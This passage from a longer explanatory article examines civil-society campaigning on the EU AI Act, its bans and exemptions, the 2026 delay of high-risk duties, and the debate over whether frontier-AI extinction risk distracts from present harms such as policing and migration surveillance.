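#ProtectNotSurveil thought the Act had failed migrants. Its members wrote that the law created a separate and weaker set of rules for police, migration and security authorities, and that these exemptions "codify impunity" for surveillance. They also objected that European companies could still sell systems abroad that the EU had banned at home. The statement was a collective one, but it matches the fear Chander had expressed in 2021 that regulation would make harmful systems look legitimate.

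Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, however, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the Act, as saying that the effort had been worth it. Supporters presented the Act as the first law of its kind, and Chander herself had called it the first binding AI legislation in the world. Even the joint assessment accepted that the partial bans were "an important signal" that the EU would forbid some uses of AI.

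Both sides have a point, partly because they are comparing the Act with different things. The coalition lost a great deal compared with the Parliament's much stronger text of June 2023. But if the negotiations had collapsed, there would have been no Act, and police use of live facial recognition would have depended on data protection law and each country's own rules. The Act also lets governments pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, so campaigners can still seek full national bans. The supporters' case is weakest on migration, where the main tools the coalition wanted to ban remain legal.

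### How much did the campaign achieve?

Amnesty International and its coalition partners wrote that they had persuaded lawmakers to require rights impact assessments and to make users of AI, as well as developers, register their systems. The order of events supports this claim, since the Commission's proposal contained neither duty, the coalition asked for both in November 2021, and both ended up in the law.

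The final law also included some of the coalition's smaller requests, in full or in part. The 2021 signatories wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies, and the final version does. They also wanted the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to protect more groups than the young, the old and the disabled. The final text adds people in a difficult social or economic situation, but not the other groups on the coalition's list, such as migrants.

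None of this proves that the coalition's campaign caused the changes. Others were asking for some of the same things, including the EU's data protection authorities, which called in June 2021 for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Chander and Jakubowska gave much of the credit for the Parliament's position on biometrics to Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by 80 organisations with more than 250,000 supporters. EDRi was involved in that campaign too, but it was separate from the work of Chander's coalition.

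During the trilogues, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that the Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live facial recognition in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Some of the bans may therefore have survived because the Parliament gave way on facial recognition.

On migration, much the same alliance had the support of more than 160 organisations but won no new bans. The Parliament rejected its main demands before the governments could do so. Campaigning seems to have worked best where many MEPs were already sympathetic and governments could secure an exception for their police. Chander's coalition probably deserves credit for the impact assessments and the wider register, but the case for crediting it with the bans is weaker.

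### Changes since 2025

Two days after the bans took effect in February 2025, the Commission published 135 pages of guidelines on how to interpret them, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. A police force can consult the guidelines on whether its software relies "solely" on profiling, but it may still have to wait for a court to settle the question.

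By the summer of 2025 the Commission was considering whether to simplify or delay the Act. In EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025), 52 organisations, academics and other experts opposed any delay and said there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. Many of the groups that had strongly criticised the Act in 2024 now had a reason to defend it, because the duties they had won were at risk.

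They did not prevent the delay. The Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, and it became law in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, which include those used in policing, migration, recruitment and welfare, will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028. The law's two main stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities they needed.

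The delay affects some of the coalition's most important gains. Rights impact assessments under Article 27 will start sixteen months late, as will the rule that police need authorisation for many retrospective facial recognition searches. The articles on registration and explanations may also achieve little before December 2027. The Omnibus does not directly postpone them, but they apply mainly to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not take effect until then.

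Public authorities can have even longer to comply. If a police force starts using a high-risk system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the system need not comply until 2 August 2030. If such a system wrongly rates a teenager as dangerous in 2028, the teenager could be an adult before the Act's safeguards apply to the system.

The Omnibus also adds to the Act's list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with conditions on when developers and users are responsible. In 2021 the coalition had asked for a quick way to add bans like these, but the EU had to pass a new law to add them.

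Another change allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and must delete the data afterwards. This could expose discrimination, but it could also lead them to collect more data about minorities, which Balayn and Gürses had warned against.

Philip Haynes, a public policy professor, notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that some civil society organisations saw the Omnibus as a retreat from consumer and human rights. Raposo (2026) made the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict and that the EU has only given itself more time.

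## What has she said about frontier AI and the companies behind it?

Chander does not appear to have publicly discussed whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. She criticizes the industry for its lobbying, its wish to regulate itself and the public money it receives. She may think frontier risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, is unlikely, less urgent than policing, or someone else's subject, but her texts don't make clear which.

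Chander's one known remark on the rules for "foundation models", the 2023 term for general-purpose models, was about how many systems the law should cover. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, quotes her complaint that the Parliament's position covered these models only "to a limited extent" and was narrower than earlier drafts. Her Social Europe article with Ella Jakubowska on the Parliament's June 2023 vote does not mention foundation models.

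### OpenAI's lobbying paper

In the spring of 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. That June, TIME published documents obtained from the Commission under freedom of information rules. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that the company had been asking EU officials for lighter rules. Its staff had met the Commission in June 2022, and in September, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, it sent officials a seven-page paper.

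OpenAI mainly asked that the AI Act not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. It argued that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google argued similarly, and wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a sensitive task, such as choosing job applicants.

The paper also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought labeling such material would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to edit, and permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

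The text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. MEPs had dropped the amendment, along with earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Developers of foundation models instead got a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. Chander read the paper at TIME's request and said, "They got what they asked for." She added that OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used the public benefits of AI to "mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation".

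OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper and that the draft law had since changed substantially. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, and a spokesperson told TIME that the company had backed the separate category for foundation models.

Chander was largely right about the outcome, but the documents do not prove that OpenAI caused it. Larger companies were lobbying for similar changes, and some MEPs had their own objections. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, thought that a high-risk label for systems like ChatGPT would catch many harmless activities. OpenAI's financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong. The same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants, and only the second use affects someone's livelihood. But an employer who buys a recruitment tool usually cannot inspect the underlying model's training data or correct its biases, which weakens OpenAI's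 argument.

Her wider complaint about corporate influence has better support. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, and 12 were with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its preferred wording beside the drafts of the three EU institutions, and few campaign groups have the staff to produce anything similar.

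### Who decides what is high-risk?

In her July 2023 Euronews article, Chander attacked another change that companies wanted. Under the Commission's proposal, any system with a purpose on the high-risk list was automatically high-risk. The Parliament added a condition that the system must also pose a "significant risk", and allowed providers to notify the authorities that theirs did not. European Civic Forum's *EU AI Act Update* (2023) warned that companies could exploit this vague phrase to avoid the safeguards. Chander objected that companies would be judging a question in which they had money at stake, and wrote that if they could choose their own labels, "the entire legislation will be compromised".

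The Parliament's legal service shared some of this concern. It advised that a compromise then under discussion gave producers wide room to decide for themselves, which seemed to conflict with the purpose of the law. Negotiators still agreed in principle on a set of exemptions in late October 2023.

Those exemptions are in Article 6 of the final Act. A provider may decide that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment that a person will make. Software that converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt.

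But under Article 6, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, a limit that matters a great deal to Chander's cause. Software that predicts which applicants will perform well cannot use the exemption, and neither can a system that scores travellers as possible threats. As adopted in 2024, the Act also made providers record their reasons for exempting a system and register it. Authorities can fine a company that mislabels a system to avoid the rules. Microsoft had asked for less scrutiny, with companies sharing their assessments only if an authority requested them.

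Chander's prediction was therefore too pessimistic about the systems she cared about most. The rule is weaker for software that influences a decision without profiling anyone. For example, the provider of a program that summarises asylum files for an official might call this preparatory work and exempt it. Yet a summary that left out one episode of torture could decide the case. The provider makes that judgement about exemption before the sale, and a supervisor may not examine it until something has gone wrong.

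### Security, public money and the cloud

Chander's fullest account of the technology industry is *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, a chapter published by the AI Now Institute in October 2024. She wrote it with Seda Gürses, one of the two Delft researchers behind *Beyond Debiasing*. The chapter connects the growth of surveillance in EU policing and migration policy with the EU's effort to make European technology companies more competitive, two policies that technology campaigners rarely discuss together.

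Chander and Gürses link migration policy and industrial policy through "securitisation", a concept from international relations. They take their definition from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), for whom securitisation happens when someone escapes the rules that would normally bind them by arguing that an "existential threat" demands urgent action. They argue that talk of security threats helps to justify new powers and databases in migration policy, and that politicians also present Europe's loss of competitiveness as a security threat to justify putting public funds into technology markets.

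Chander and Gürses do not discuss human extinction, though readers who know the debate about frontier AI could easily take "existential threat" that way here. The concept explains what a claim of danger allows people to do. Someone could use it to study how governments respond to warnings about AI, but not to establish whether the danger is real.

Some of the money goes directly to surveillance. Chander and Gürses cite Statewatch's finding that the 2023 procurement plan of Frontex, the EU border agency, included €260 million for IT systems and €180 million for border-surveillance equipment. Private contractors do much of this work, which gives them a commercial interest in migration policy.

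The benefit to cloud companies is less visible. Chander and Gürses argue that policymakers treat cloud computing as a product that an organisation buys and uses, when it is closer to a factory in which the organisation does its work. If a public transport company moves its ticketing, timetables and maintenance records to a cloud provider, for example, the provider's systems influence how the company plans its services and what it spends, and make the provider harder to leave. Because Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple dominate this infrastructure, an EU programme that pushes more organisations to digitalise could make Europe more dependent on American companies, even if it was meant to reduce that dependence.

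This is why they want to redistribute money and political effort from punitive technology to social and environmental needs. They think data protection and competition law often fail to address the problem. Breaking up a cloud monopoly, for instance, would not stop a border agency from buying surveillance drones from smaller firms.

The account of dependence is plausible, but the evidence for the financial argument is thin. The Frontex figures show that the EU spends heavily on border technology, but not that the money came from social budgets or that much of it reached the four cloud companies. Chander and Gürses also assume that securitisation does not make people safer, which supporters of stricter borders would dispute. They do not say which budgets the EU should cut or which services should get the money.

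### What other campaigners said about extinction

Some of Chander's allies did take a public position on frontier risk. In October 2023, two days before the UK government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In the full letter, published by the British trade union federation TUC, they called the summit a closed event that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They complained that the corporations building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules, while workers were already losing their jobs because of algorithmic decisions and police were using discredited predictive tools. Dealing with present harms, they wrote, would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

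Access Now, Amnesty International and Privacy International signed the letter. Cantwell-Corn also lists the AI Now Institute in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Neither the organisers' announcements nor Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names Chander, EDRi or Equinox. These lists are selective, so one of the three may have signed, but the letter cannot serve as evidence of Chander's views.

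AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that studies automated decisions, set out a more detailed position two years later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities. They mainly criticized longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any present injustice. Loi and colleagues objected that such probabilities are experts' opinions about something unprecedented, and that the calculation doesn't give human rights a proper place.

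They described another path to catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against serious threats. This argument would connect Chander's concerns with long-term risk, though she does not appear to have made it herself.

People who accept the objection to longtermism still have reason to worry about extinction. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Uncertainty about the 1% figure, which Loi and colleagues could point out, is not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

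### Does frontier risk distract from present harm?

Critics of the frontier-risk debate argue that politicians, journalists and funders have limited time and money, so attention to a future catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI already harms. Some add that the debate benefits AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in 2023 that talk of existential risk gave technology firms access to political leaders and let them make voluntary promises about a distant future. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with cigarette companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks.

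Sunak had defended the summit's focus in advance. According to Computer Weekly, he said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. He also pointed to £100 million for a government taskforce to test models, because only their developers were testing them at the time. This is a reasonable case for public testing, which critics of corporate self-regulation might welcome, but it does not explain why the summit gave so little room to affected workers and communities.

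Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one kind of risk, though ministers with limited time may still have to choose which to address.

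The funding figures are harder to interpret. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, directed to AI safety research, a large sum compared with the budgets of most campaign groups. But the University of Oxford (2024) publicised an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Neither figure is evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on racism or surveillance.

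The history of the AI Act gives the distraction argument only limited support. The Parliament voted for its strongest bans on police technology in June 2023, when warnings about extinction were prominent. The late dispute over general-purpose models may have left less time to negotiate the rules on policing, but it was mainly about competitiveness. The exceptions for police came from governments that wanted to use the tools.

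Public interest in extinction then declined, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If talk of extinction had been drawing attention away from present harms, this decline should have helped the Act's safeguards. But Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration, and the EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Commercial and political pressure seems to have threatened the safeguards more than talk of extinction did.

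### Rules that both camps wanted

Many people worried about frontier risk wanted binding duties on the companies that build general-purpose models, as did many people worried about discrimination. Both groups faced the same opponents. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed France, Germany and Italy for blocking rules on foundation models after intense lobbying by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

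The companies did not get everything they wanted. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, which Tech Policy Press describes as a major change from the Commission's proposal. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory recitals mention both discrimination and loss of human control as examples of such risk, so one evaluation could look for both.

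The two camps could still disagree about which models to regulate. In 2023, Google wanted the law to focus only on the most capable models when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Someone worried only about loss of control might accept a focus on the most capable models. Chander's complaint about the Parliament's narrow coverage suggests she would not, and small models can also discriminate. EDRi and Equinox later joined other groups in defending the law as a whole, and both signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* alongside AlgorithmWatch.

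The 2023 statements come from an earlier stage of this debate. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so developers of frontier models now face binding EU rules as well as their voluntary promises. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that millions of people had learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, and that lawmakers and investors were asking why companies were racing to build the technology.
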